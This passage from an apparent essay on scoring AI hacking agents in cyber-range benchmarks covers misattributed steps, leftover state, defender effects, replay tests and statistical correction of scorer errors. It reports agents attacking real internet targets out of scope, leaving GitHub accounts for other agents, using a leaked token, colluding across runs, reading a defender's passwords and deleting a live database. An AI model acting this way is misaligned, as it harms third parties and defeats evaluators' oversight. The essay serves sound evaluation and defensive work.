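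Crashes can also remove part of a network while the rest keeps working. In the first session on the enterprise scenario without a defender, Opus 4.6 compromised 6 of 13 hosts, and the researchers note that workstation crashes prevented it from compromising everything. If all three of the scenario's workstations were out of reach, the fairer figure is 6 of 10 hosts (60 per cent) instead of 6 of 13 (46 per cent).

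That is still below the second session's 11/13. The agent may have done worse the first time, or it may have needed a workstation to reach other hosts. If it needed a workstation, removing only the crashed machines from the total would not be enough, because the crash would also have closed the routes through them.

When no agent takes an edge, it can similarly be unclear whether the edge works. In the undefended Enterprise A run, the agent never reached the databases. The agent could have failed, or the service leading to them could have been faulty. The results for a run with a defender on one employee machine list 21 flags, but the web servers and employee machines have only 20 between them. If the count is right, the agent got at least one flag from a database, so some route to the databases existed, though the count doesn't show whether it was the planned one.

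### How common are such errors?

Agents have also gone beyond the evaluators' list in Zero Energy and in the web part of Liu and colleagues' benchmark. These unlisted finds complicate comparisons between test conditions. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks when it received only the address of each application, and 33.0 per cent with more concrete hints. The hints identify the pages that contain listed flaws and, at the most detailed level, the type of each flaw. This makes the work easier but also steers the agent away from unlisted flaws, which would not count towards its score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a closer match between the agent's search and the list.

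These cases show that the errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Researchers tend to notice an unplanned route when it produces something odd, such as a score of 16/15 or a visit to a page of solutions. They are much less likely to notice a default password that leads to a plausible number of flags. The published cases are therefore a poor sample, and nobody has counted the similar runs that went unexamined.

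Even within one study, the share of flags that depended on the default password is uncertain. Opus 4.6 captured 67 flags across the eight undefended MHBench networks, and all 20 from Enterprise A depended on the password. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't describe the route to root for the other 47, which may have depended on the same password, so the share could be anywhere from about 30 to 100 per cent.

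The exact share would still not apply to other agents. The agent in this study had instructions to try default credentials early, before slower attacks such as exhaustive password guessing. An agent without that instruction might have given up when the two exploits failed, and one that always tried passwords first would never have run the exploits.

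## Recorded runs affected by earlier runs, other agents and defenders

A default password gives every agent the same shortcut, but other shortcuts exist only because an earlier agent created them or someone else is changing the range during the run. The best-known case comes from July 2026, when AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

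AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of these runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests and has found no resulting harm. More important for scoring, AISI also found that agents reused what other agents had left behind and that some task prompts were wrong.

### Accounts left outside the range

Each agent worked in a virtual machine that was isolated from AISI's other systems but had open internet access so that the agent could download tools. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used those accounts and files.

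Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes an access token, a string that works much like a password, as one link between runs that should have been separate. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a token that another developer's agent had left in public, so the leftover state passed between models as well as between runs.

If a reference graph had an edge for getting control of such an account, a scorer that checked only who controlled it would wrongly credit GPT-5.6 Sol with an edge that belongs to the agent that created the account. GPT-5.6 Sol took a different edge by finding and using the token. This may not have changed any scores, since OpenAI describes the token's use as part of a search for a way into the range and reports that the task didn't require it.

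Resetting the virtual machines would not have helped, because a reset restores each machine from a snapshot and GitHub's servers are not in it. The next agent starts on a clean machine, searches the web and finds the account. In the formal graph, the starting state S_o includes everything the agent can reach, and a reset restores only part of it. State can survive anywhere outside the reset that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a public website, a package server shared by several runs or the evaluator's own management machine. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left. Some of the agents were also running at the same time, so a reset between runs would have come too late for them.

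The order of runs could distort a comparison between models. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain route by itself, and once one agent has found it, every later agent can reuse it. Over ten runs in sequence, the expected success rate is 41 per cent. If one model makes the first five runs and an equally good model makes the last five, their expected rates are 26 and 56 per cent, a difference due entirely to the order of the runs.

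Restoring a snapshot can also introduce errors. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines, which they restored before every two-hour episode. A technical mishap once wiped the whole network, and the researchers had to put back by hand some later additions that the snapshots lacked. A reference graph drawn before such a repair may no longer describe the network.

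### Prompts that ruled out the intended route

In a number of the July runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go out of scope to solve the task. Chaos Labs attributes this to a configuration error that marked the intended entry point as out of scope.

In the six-edge network, this would be like telling the agent not to take e1. Every edge still works, so a check of the network would find no fault. But an agent that obeys the prompt has a coverage of 0/6, while one that ignores it can earn the usual 3/6 or 4/6, so the score measures disobedience as much as skill. If an agent avoids the entry point as instructed and reaches the database by an unplanned route, inferred credit adds another error, because the scorer would credit the agent with e1, the step it deliberately avoided.

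The evaluator should exclude these runs from an average of hacking ability, or at least report them separately. AISI doesn't think the prompts fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. These checks have to cover the prompt as well as the network, because a script that carries out the intended attack would succeed even if the prompt forbade it.

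### Attacks that continue over several sessions

State can also carry over when one agent attacks the same range repeatedly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 needed about 48 hours over five sessions to conquer their military scenario. Their table lists only four sessions without a defender, totaling 47 hours and 57 minutes, so the fifth was either very short or a miscount. The table also lists two later sessions with a defender.

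| Session | Defender | Duration | Hosts under full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 |
| 2 | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 |
| 3 | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 |
| 4 | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 |
| With Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| With alias2-mini | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The outcome of the third session is "re-confirmed access", which could mean that the agent repeated the attack from the beginning or that it logged in with passwords from an earlier session. A scorer that saw only the third session would credit the agent with breaking in to three hosts. This is correct if the agent repeated the attack, but if it reused passwords, the break-ins belong to the earlier session and the third contains only logins.

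The fourth session is harder to interpret because it ended with 16 hosts, yet the paper gives the second session, with 8, as the best single-session result. This would make sense if the fourth session depended on earlier work. The counts aren't running totals, because the third is lower than the second, but the agent may have used saved passwords or notes to get back into hosts it already knew. The researchers had their agents save findings about each host to files because the agents lost track of credentials in long sessions. If those files survived between sessions, the agent could have started with earlier findings even on a freshly restored range.

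Carryover of findings between sessions matters little for pooled coverage, since every session used the same model. It matters more for comparing single agents with teams, which the undefended sessions were also used to do. The researchers chose the team design because it performed better, but if the teams had the later sessions, some of their advantage could have come from what earlier sessions had already found.

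### Traces of earlier intrusions that belong in the range

Some leftover state is deliberate. The military and enterprise scenarios both begin after a fictional intruder has broken in. In the enterprise network, a defender found unauthorised accounts and a malicious service on the load balancer, the machine that distributes traffic among servers. In the military scenario, the server that manages one organisation's accounts had malware on it.

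If the agent logs in to the load balancer through one of the planted accounts, it should get credit for finding and using the account but not for creating it, because that edge belongs to the fictional intruder. A scorer that treats an unauthorised account as proof of compromise would give the agent credit before it had run any commands. The reference graph therefore has to list the planted traces in S_o, which also lets the evaluator distinguish them from accounts that a previous run left by accident.

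Old log entries cause a similar problem. In the military scenario, a defender found signs in the logs that someone had moved between machines in November 2023. The date rules out the agent, but a scorer that searched for the technique without checking the date could still credit the agent with it.

### Passwords that came from the defender

A defender can open a route for an attacker, although range builders usually treat defenders as obstacles. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, the attacking and defending agents shared a management host. The attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for the monitoring system and every managed machine, and used those passwords to bypass the defences entirely.

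A scorer would see successful administrator logins and probably credit a known way of getting the passwords, such as extracting them from a compromised server. The attacker did log in, but it got the passwords because the evaluators had put the attacker and defender on one host, and no edge in the simulated network led to them. Adding an edge for this to the graph would be wrong for undefended runs, where the defender's instructions don't exist. Leaving the fault in place would bias any comparison, because adding a defender would make the attack easier however well the defender performed. The researchers moved the agents to separate machines.

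In a subtler case from the enterprise scenario, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords of all the accounts in the Windows domain, which closed some of the attacker's routes. The monitoring system recorded the commands used, including a new administrator password, and the defender had not changed that system's factory password. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, read the new administrator password and took over the domain.

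This edge belongs to the attacker, which found it by exploring the network, but no graph drawn before the run could contain it because the password did not exist yet. When alias2-mini defended the same scenario and changed no domain passwords, the attacker found a different administrator password in the same monitoring data. The edge "found an administrator password in the monitoring data" describes both runs, but the defender created the opportunity in only one of them.

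### Which failures a defender caused

The but-for test also applies to defenders, who get credit for the edges an attacker did not take. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measure a defender's success as the share of flags that the attacker failed to capture. On Enterprise A, a 30-host network, they placed a single Opus 4.6 defender on one host at a time. Without a defender, the attacker had captured 20 of the 30 flags.

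| Defender's host | Flags captured | Published defence success | Change from no defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web server | 18 | 40% | 2 fewer |
| A database | 20 | 33% | None |
| An employee machine | 21 | 30% | 1 more |

The defender on the database scored 33 per cent, although the attacker never reached that part of the network. The attacker captured as many flags as it had with no defender present, and the ten flags the defender was credited with protecting had gone uncaptured then too. A measure that subtracts the undefended result would give the defender zero.

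The web server defender did change the outcome, but by accident. It locked itself out by blocking all traffic to its host before allowing its own connection. The block also cut the attacker off from that server and the employee machine behind it, and the two missing flags were presumably on these two hosts. The attacker captured the other 18 flags on web servers and employee machines. Its skill had not declined, so a fair score excludes the two unreachable hosts from the total, as with the blocked e3 in the six-edge network.

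Whether the defender deserves credit for the two flags depends on whether defence includes keeping servers usable. The defenders that kept the attacker to zero flags on this network also made every server unreachable, which protects the servers from attackers but makes them useless to their owner. The measure does not penalise this.

Nyberg and colleagues penalize their defenders for shutting down or isolating machines. When simulated employees were using the network and the attacker followed its most direct route, a defender that did nothing received an average total penalty of 2,883 points. The best automated defender received 5,812, and three human operators averaged 2,956, almost the same as doing nothing. The automated defender reduced the damage from the attack, but the penalty for its own actions was larger than that reduction.

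In a number of early rounds, a fault kept the scripted attacker from working properly, and the researchers attributed its poor results to the defenders. They noticed this serious error only when they ran the do-nothing policy, with no active defence, and the attacker still achieved almost nothing. After that, they used the first period of each day to confirm that the attacker could succeed when nobody interrupted it.

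Even a log of the defender's commands is weak evidence of what happened to the network. Nyberg and colleagues assumed that every defensive command succeeded, but some never ran, for example because a queue was full. At first, their simulated employees could also turn machines on, and they restarted hosts that the defender had shut down. If an attacker then took one of those hosts, a scorer relying on the defender's log might credit the attacker with overcoming a shutdown that an employee had reversed.

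Alerts can also mislead. With no attacker or defender in the network, each type of attack step had an average 1.7 per cent chance of a false alert per time step, or 3.3 per cent when simulated employees were active. The system checked for alerts every 30 seconds, so a two-hour episode has 240 time steps and an average of about 4 false alerts for each type of attack step, or 8 with employees. The false alerts may have been concentrated on a few types of step, but a scorer that credited an edge after a single alert would still credit attacks that never happened. A mapping mistake also kept one type of step, connecting to another subnet, from ever appearing in the alerts.

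### A successful defence with several possible causes

The two defended sessions in the military scenario both ended with no hosts compromised, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give different explanations for the two results. They credit the Opus 4.6 defender with detecting the attacker in 32 minutes and blocking it within another 16. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the internal network while the attack came from outside. They attribute its result mainly to protections already in the range, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

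This account is unusually candid. If the existing protections kept the attacker out for over four and a half hours without much help, they might have done the same in Opus 4.6's session. Its block would then fail the but-for test, at least for the first few hours, because the attack would have failed anyway, just as the forest would have burned with only one of the two fires.

The undefended sessions suggest the opposite. The same protections were presumably in place in the first session, and the attacker still took control of three firewalls in 4 hours and 10 minutes. Either the defenders made some difference or the attacker was luckier in the first session, and one session for each condition is too few to tell which.

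The published comparison is between 16 hosts reached without a defender and zero reached against either defender. The attacker had 48 hours over several sessions to reach the 16 hosts, but less than seven hours against either defender. The comparison closest in duration is 3 hosts against zero, which makes the defenders look less effective than the published one does.

The enterprise scenario has the same weakness. The paper reports that the Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of compromised hosts by 45 per cent, from 11 to 6. But the 11 comes from the attacker's better result in two undefended sessions. In the other, crashed workstations held the attacker back, and it also compromised 6 hosts. The defended attack took 12 hours instead of about 4, which is better evidence of an effect, but this also comes from a single defended session.

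To separate these explanations, an evaluator needs repeated runs that differ only in the suspected cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) does this for reported accidents with AI agents. In one case, an agent had deleted a company's live database, reportedly because tests shared it. When the researchers rebuilt the situation, current models deleted the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. For the military scenario, the equivalent would be to run the same attacker against the same protections, under the same time limit, with and without a defender.

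### Whether an edge belongs to an agent, a team or a run

When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attackers in groups, the lead agent decided how many helpers to create. Suppose one agent in the six-edge network takes e1 and e2, then passes the root login to a second agent, which takes e3. The team's coverage is 3/6 and its path optimality is 1.00. If the agents are scored separately, the first has a coverage of 2/6 and the second 1/6, and neither has a complete path.

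Inferred credit counts some steps twice here if the scorer judges each agent separately. The scorer finds the second agent at the database and credits it with e1, e2 and e3, and it credits the first with e1 and e2, so the agents earn five credits for three steps. Helpers that can't communicate can cause the same error because they still share the network. One helper may find a session that another opened, and its log won't record where the session came from.

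Path optimality is ambiguous when agents work in parallel. If one agent takes e1, e2 and e3 while another takes e1, e4, e5 and e6, the team covers six distinct edges. Its path optimality is 3/3, or 1.00, if the scorer uses the shorter route, 3/6, or 0.50, if the scorer counts each distinct edge once, and 3/7, or 0.43, if e1 counts twice. A scorer can use the shorter route to measure how directly the team could get in, or the full count to measure how much work it did.

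Teams also have an advantage in coverage that has little to do with teamwork. If five agents each have an independent 30 per cent chance of taking e4, the chance that at least one takes it is 83 per cent. The fair comparison for a team of five is therefore the pooled coverage of five separate runs with the same total budget, not the coverage of one run.

Whether to credit the team or an individual agent depends on the claim. The team should get credit when the question is whether a system can break into a network. Testing whether a model can raise its privileges requires knowing which agent did so, from what starting point and with whose information, especially if the team mixes models. The log therefore has to record which agent ran each command and where each password came from.

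The same choice arises for defenders. In the enterprise scenario, alias2-mini ran 66 agents in parallel, and one of them changed a login setting that locked the whole group out in the fourth hour. The loss of the defence is attributable to the team, although a single agent made the error.

Agents in separate runs can also work together without the evaluator's knowledge. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation, disclosed in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and agents obtained flags without the required exploits. When runs share discoveries, even a whole run is too small a unit of analysis. If a hundred successes all depend on one agent's discovery, they are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

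## Tests that find and correct wrongly credited steps

Evaluators can look for wrongly credited steps before, during and after a run. Some checks are established practice, such as restoring machines between runs and planting random strings on targets. Others, such as disabling an edge to see whether agents still get past it, are proposals based on how the errors arise.

### Searching for missing routes

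MHBench's path verifier, an established check, confirms that every goal in the networks Singer and colleagues generate can be reached by at least one valid path. This keeps impossible tasks out of the benchmark.

Ruling out other routes takes much more work than finding one path to each goal. One generated network has 41 hosts and 7 goals, so the verifier needs to find only seven paths. A complete search would have to check up to 1,640 ordered pairs of hosts (41 × 40), and for each pair, every service and account that might let an attacker move from the first host to the second. Connected subnets in these networks allow all traffic between them, so one forgotten password can add many edges.

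The easiest way to look for such edges would be to inventory the running machines. The evaluator has administrator access, so a script could list every account, try factory passwords on every login service, and compare the open services and file permissions with the design. This proposed check would probably have found the default password that gave an agent root on Enterprise A.

An evaluator could disable every modelled edge into a state and let agents attack. If an agent still reaches the state, the graph lacks a route. In the six-edge network, testing the database this way means disabling both e3 and e6. Disabling e3 alone would leave the file server route open, so an agent that reached the database would not show that a route is missing. Disabling e1 would also close every modelled route, but the test would then miss the factory password, which the agent can use only from the web server.

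The Enterprise A run was almost such a test, by accident. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that both privilege exploits failed because the machines were patched, yet the agent still became root.

If no agent gets through, the result is weaker. When ten agents attack the range with the edge disabled, all ten would still miss a shortcut about 5 per cent of the time if each had a 26 per cent chance of finding it. With thirty agents, the same is true of a shortcut that each had about a 10 per cent chance of finding. These limits apply only to the models tested, and a stronger model may find a shortcut they missed.

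Any search also needs a positive control, which shows that it can find routes already known to exist. Singer and colleagues ran Caldera, an automated attack tool with more than 1,000 actions, on ten MHBench networks. Even its most exhaustive strategy captured no critical asset, although every network had a working route. If Caldera found no unmodelled edges in these networks, its failure would therefore be almost no evidence that none exist.

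### Starting from a known state

DeepRed has the clearest published reset procedure. Al-Kaswan and colleagues start each run from a clean snapshot of the agent's machine and connect it to the challenge machine over a private network. Afterward they save the log, restore the agent's machine, and reset or reload the challenge machine. Restoring the agent's machine removes command history, temporary files and any credentials the agent generated.

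The private network matters as much here as the snapshots. DeepRed's agents can search the web only through a tool that filters out known solutions, so they have no obvious place to leave an account for the next agent. In AISI's July runs, open internet access gave agents many such places.

A snapshot gives every run the same starting state, but that state can be wrong. If someone tests the attack before taking the snapshot, any account the test left behind will be there in every run. Evaluators could catch this by listing the accounts, sessions, scheduled jobs, services and firewall rules before each run and comparing them with a written description of the intended starting state. The previous snapshot is not a reliable reference because it may have the same fault.

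Resets also destroy evidence. DeepRed's saved log contains the agent's commands and their output, but the target's own login records disappear when the machine goes back to its snapshot. Copying those records before each reset would take little effort and could settle later disputes about where a session came from.

### Secrets that identify a route

Some benchmarks plant a new secret for each run. *Mako* (2026), which describes an agent system for attacking web applications, puts a random flag of 32 hexadecimal digits into each target whenever it builds one. The flag doesn't exist until then, so a model can't have memorised it or copied it from a published solution. Software searches the raw output of every tool for the flag, and the agent's own report of success does not count.

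A fresh flag would have prevented the kind of copying that inflated the Dante result, but it doesn't identify the route, because each target has only one flag. *Mako* treats a flag in the output as proof of genuine exploitation, on the grounds that only a complete exploit can reach it. The flag doesn't show which exploit the agent used, though, and Conde and colleagues found that a target can have several flaws.

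The random strings that Liu and colleagues plant in databases have the same limit, so the researchers also check the web address. Their marker files have fixed names, so a file looks the same in every run. The instructions warn agents that the scorer can detect markers written through the container platform instead of through an attack, but the published description of the verifier mentions only a check that the file exists. If each marker had to contain a random code issued for that run, the scorer could at least detect a file left over from an earlier run.

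A natural extension would be to give each edge its own secret, which neither benchmark does. For edges that use stored passwords, the evaluator could create a separate database account for each planned route. In the six-edge network, the password on the web server would open one account and the password on the backup host another. The evaluator could then tell from the database's login record whether the agent took e3, e6 or the factory login. Web flaws are harder to separate this way because each vulnerable page would need its own database account, able to read only that page's secret string, which makes the application less realistic.

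Secrets are poor evidence of how an agent escalated its privileges. An agent with root can read every file on the host, so one that logged in to a leftover root account can also read a secret meant to prove the use of a particular exploit.

Changing the secrets between runs also stops a password saved in one session from working in the next. If an old secret turns up in a new run, the evaluator knows that something carried over. Changing the secrets could have shown whether the third session in the military scenario was a new attack or a login with old credentials.

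### Linking a command to its effect

For privilege escalation, the evaluator needs records from the target. If the target logs the account, source host and parent process of each new session, the parent process can show whether a root session came from the vulnerable program or from an ordinary login. The software that passes on the agent's commands could also give each command an identifier, so that a scorer can match the command to the session it opened. These are proposals, but part of the groundwork exists. Liu and colleagues route all traffic between the agent and its model through a proxy that records timestamps, tool calls and errors in one format for every agent.

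Timestamps help only if the clocks agree. Suppose the agent's log shows an exploit at 10:00:05, and the target recorded a new root session at 10:00:03. If the clocks are accurate, the exploit can't have opened the session. But if the target's clock may be five seconds slow, the exploit could have come first. Comparing the times both machines record for a harmless command, at the start and end of each run, would reveal any difference between the clocks. The marker files are also limited in timing, because Liu and colleagues' verifier visits each host periodically and can date a compromise only to the interval between two visits.

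Each agent needs its own file system, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found when an attacker read the defender's instructions. They then put the agents on separate machines, but the machines shared a subnet, and the researchers also had to tell the attacker that the defender's machine was out of scope. An agent that can't read another's files directly can still attack the machine that holds them.

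The same researchers call for either network isolation or automated provenance tracking, which would record where each piece of information came from. They suggest the tracking for detecting copied solutions, but it could also show whether a password came from a file on the target, a guess or another agent.

### Replaying a run with one edge removed

After a run, the evaluator can repeat the agent's commands in a clean copy of the range and then change one thing at a time. Two benchmarks already do part of this for single flaws. Liu and colleagues' verifier tests the agent's exploit for each web flaw, and SEC-bench Pro's comparison with a repaired program amounts to removing one edge from the attack graph. Applying the method to a whole attack path is a proposal.

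Suppose an agent ran an exploit and tried a default password, and then had access to the database. The evaluator first replays the run unchanged to confirm that it still gains access. The evaluator then replays it twice more, once without the exploit and once without the password attempt.

| Exploit's flaw repaired | Factory password changed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access lost | Access survives | The exploit gave access |
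| Access survives | Access lost | The password gave access |
| Access survives | Access survives | Either was enough, or there is a third route |
| Access lost | Access lost | The agent needed both |

In the third case, the evaluator can remove both candidates at once. If access remains, there is a third route. If it doesn't, either candidate was enough, and only the records of the original run can show which one took effect first.

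The replay should repeat the recorded commands instead of letting the agent choose again. An agent that finds one route closed may take another, and could still gain access for a reason unrelated to the original run. Repeating the commands is a practical version of Halpern's second condition, because it holds the agent's other choices at their actual values. If the range has new secrets, the evaluator has to replace any passwords or session codes in the recorded commands with the new values.

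The repair also has to be narrow, or it may remove unrelated effects, like the two crashes that SEC-bench Pro's simple rule wrongly credited. For example, updating a whole operating system to close one privilege flaw could change dozens of other things.

A single replay is unreliable because some exploits work only part of the time, and services can start slowly or crash. Suppose the unchanged replay succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. If the replay with the edge removed never succeeds in 10 attempts, the edge clearly mattered. If it succeeds in 5 of 10, the evidence is weak, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 35 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

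More replays can't always show whether a step was needed in the original run. If a maintenance job loosens a file's permissions at a random time, the agent will need root to open the file in some replays but not in others. A thousand replays would give a good estimate of how often root is needed, but would not reveal whether it was needed in the original run. To find out, the evaluator needs the file records from that run.

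### Four labels for a step

The evidence from these checks can feed a simple decision rule. It is a proposal, and it applies to each new access separately:

1. Did the access depend on something outside the range's normal starting state and operation, such as an account from an earlier run, another agent's token, a published solution or the evaluator's own equipment? If so, the label is "access not earned in this run".
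2. If not, does the evidence identify the action that gave the access? If it doesn't, the label is "undetermined".
3. If it does, is that action in the reference graph? The label is "credited edge" if it is and "unmodelled edge" if it isn't.

If the evidence can't answer the first question, the label is also "undetermined".

The first question distinguishes a factory password, which is part of the range for every agent even if nobody intended it, from a leftover account, which only later agents can use. By the same reasoning, if a maintenance script the builders included exposes a file in every run, reading that file is an unmodelled edge.

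| Label | Coverage | Path optimality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited edge | Counts | Counts as a step | A factory password that the design lists as a route |
| Unmodelled edge | Reported separately | Needs an amended graph | A factory password that the builders forgot |
| Access not earned in this run | Does not count | No score for a path that depends on it | A root account from an earlier run |
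| Undetermined | Counts only in the upper bound | Reported as a range, if possible | A root session with no record of its origin |

Each step has its own label. If an agent logs in to a leftover root account and then takes e3, it gets credit for e3 but not for e2. If two routes were used together and either alone would have been enough, the label is "undetermined" unless the evaluator chose a rule for such cases before the run.

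The rule requires more evidence than most benchmarks collect, so many steps in existing logs would probably be labeled "undetermined". A step without the necessary evidence in the log keeps that label even if raters agree about it.

### Whether to amend the graph

An evaluator who confirms an unmodelled edge can add it to the graph, leave the graph alone, or close the route in the range.

Adding a missing edge makes the graph more accurate, but the evaluator then has to rescore every earlier run, which is possible only if the old logs include the actions that matched nothing at the time. The graph will also grow as stronger agents find more routes. If an agent covered three of six edges and later models' runs add six more, its coverage falls from 50 to 25 per cent although its own runs haven't changed. The new figure is its correct share of the known edges, but it can't be compared fairly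 with another model's score on the old graph.

A fixed graph keeps scores comparable over time but leaves out some of the best attacks. An agent that finds more shortcuts may take fewer planned edges, so a stronger agent can have lower coverage. Reporting unmodelled edges in a separate column reduces this problem. Liu and colleagues similarly keep unlisted web flaws separate from their main score.

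Closing the shortcut changes the test. An agent that used it might have taken a planned route instead, or might have failed, so the evaluator can't use its old log to score it on the repaired range. The evaluator has to run every model again, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn an older one.

For most benchmarks, the best compromise is probably to keep the original graph for tracking long-term trends and to rescore all the models on an amended graph when comparing them matters. Both the graph and the range then need version numbers, because a benchmark's name isn't enough to identify what was tested. Singer and colleagues' MHBench networks have 22 to 50 hosts, while the networks Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attacked under the same name have 2 to 30. Singer and colleagues expect the benchmark to keep changing, partly because developers may train models on the public version.

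### Correcting the overall rate

An evaluator can label a sample of runs by hand, use it to estimate the scorer's error rates and correct the total, because replaying and labelling hundreds of runs would take too long. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this for language-model judges with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978.

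Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the chance that the scorer credits an edge the agent took. Specificity is the chance that it withholds credit for an edge the agent did not take. The observed rate combines correct and mistaken credits:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

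In the earlier example of ten runs, the scorer inferred that the agent took e2 in seven, but the agent took it in only three. The scorer credited all three, so sensitivity is 1. Of the seven runs without e2, the scorer correctly rejected three, so specificity is 3/7. The formula gives (0.70 + 3/7 − 1) / (3/7), or 0.30.

The figure of 0.30 is the share of runs in which the agent took e2, not its success rate when it tried. Calculating the success rate also requires labels for the attempts. The agent tried e2 in 60 per cent of the runs, so its success rate per attempt is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

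The formula also shows the direction of the error. A scorer that credits every real step and some false ones can only overstate the rate, while one that misses real steps but credits no false ones can only understate it. According to Lee and colleagues, a scorer that makes both mistakes overstates low rates and understates high ones.

The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because its denominator is then zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes this case. It would happen if every run reached the database and the scorer credited e2 in all of them. The observed rate would then be 100 per cent however often the agent took e2.

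A denominator that is positive but small makes the corrected rate very uncertain. Suppose a scorer credits e2 in 70 per cent of 200 runs, and the evaluator labels 50 other runs from the same agent by hand. The agent took e2 in 15 of the 50, and the scorer credited e2 in all 15, but also in 20 of the 35 runs where the agent did not take it. The corrected rate is again 30 per cent, but Lee and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for uncertainty in both sets of runs, runs from 0 to about 66 per cent. The 50 hand labels alone also give 30 per cent, with a narrower interval of about 19 to 44 per cent (by Wilson's method), so with a scorer this poor the evaluator would do better to ignore its 200 judgements.

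About two-thirds of the variance in that example comes from uncertainty about specificity, so further labels should go mainly to runs without e2. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of label is more useful. An evaluator can also produce runs without e2 by disabling it in a cyber range. Any credit for e2 in those runs is an error, and nobody has to read the log to identify it. But the agent may behave differently when e2 is disabled, so specificity in those runs may differ from specificity in ordinary ones.

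### Why each model needs its own error rates

Applying the error rates measured on one agent to the others saves a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on a new set of cases if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is really correct. Inferred credit doesn't meet this condition, because its errors depend on how often an agent reaches the database by a shortcut, which varies between agents.

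The three agents from the earlier comparison show how badly this can fail. The last column shows each agent's result corrected with agent A's specificity of 3/7.

| Agent | Credited with e2 | Took e2 | Agent's own specificity | Corrected with A's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 3/7 | 30% |
| B | 100% | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| C | 80% | 0% | 1/5 | 53% |

The true order is A, B, C, but the corrected order is B, C, A, and C, which never took e2, appears to have taken it in more than half of its runs. Using C's own specificity would give the correct estimate of zero. The same change for B makes the denominator zero, so B needs hand labels for every run.

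Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers to biology questions from two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but appeared 12.7 points worse in the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points.

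Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the formula. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Any difference in the judge's error rates between the models biases the comparison, and a small denominator magnifies that bias. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful, running from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

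Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the evaluated model's own hand-labelled accuracy and uses the judge only to adjust it, giving a poor judge less weight. It correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

Checking whether the judge's quality differs between models is sensible but not enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data were consistent with the judge being equally good on both. Using shared error rates still made Gemma look 8.9 points worse, and the interval excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and their intervals for each model, and weakening the conclusion when these look bad instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

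With only ten runs per model, as in many cyber range evaluations, an evaluator should probably skip the correction and label every run, because ten logs are too few to estimate two error rates.

### Reporting bounds

When the evaluator knows the error rates only roughly, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single corrected figure. Suppose the observed rate is 70 per cent, sensitivity is 1, and specificity is between 0.3 and 0.5. The formula gives a true rate of 0 if specificity is 0.3 and 40 per cent if it is 0.5. If sensitivity could be as low as 0.9, the upper bound rises to 50 per cent. These bounds don't include chance variation between runs, which needs a confidence interval as well.

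The hand labels may also be wrong, particularly if the log doesn't record where a session came from. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds for this case and shows that the data allow only some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. Using the worst value of each separately therefore gives a wider range than necessary.

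Bounds can also help with the runs in which an agent never tried an edge. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) addresses a similar gap in early COVID-19 data, where the people tested were not a random sample. It limits how selective the testing could have been and uses those limits to bound infection prevalence in the whole population.

In the example of ten runs, the agent's success rate at e2 would have been between 30 and 70 per cent if it had always tried that step. If the evaluator assumes that the agent would have done no better in the four shortcut runs than in the six where it tried e2, the upper bound falls to 50 per cent. The evaluator should publish that assumption alongside the bound, because it may be wrong.
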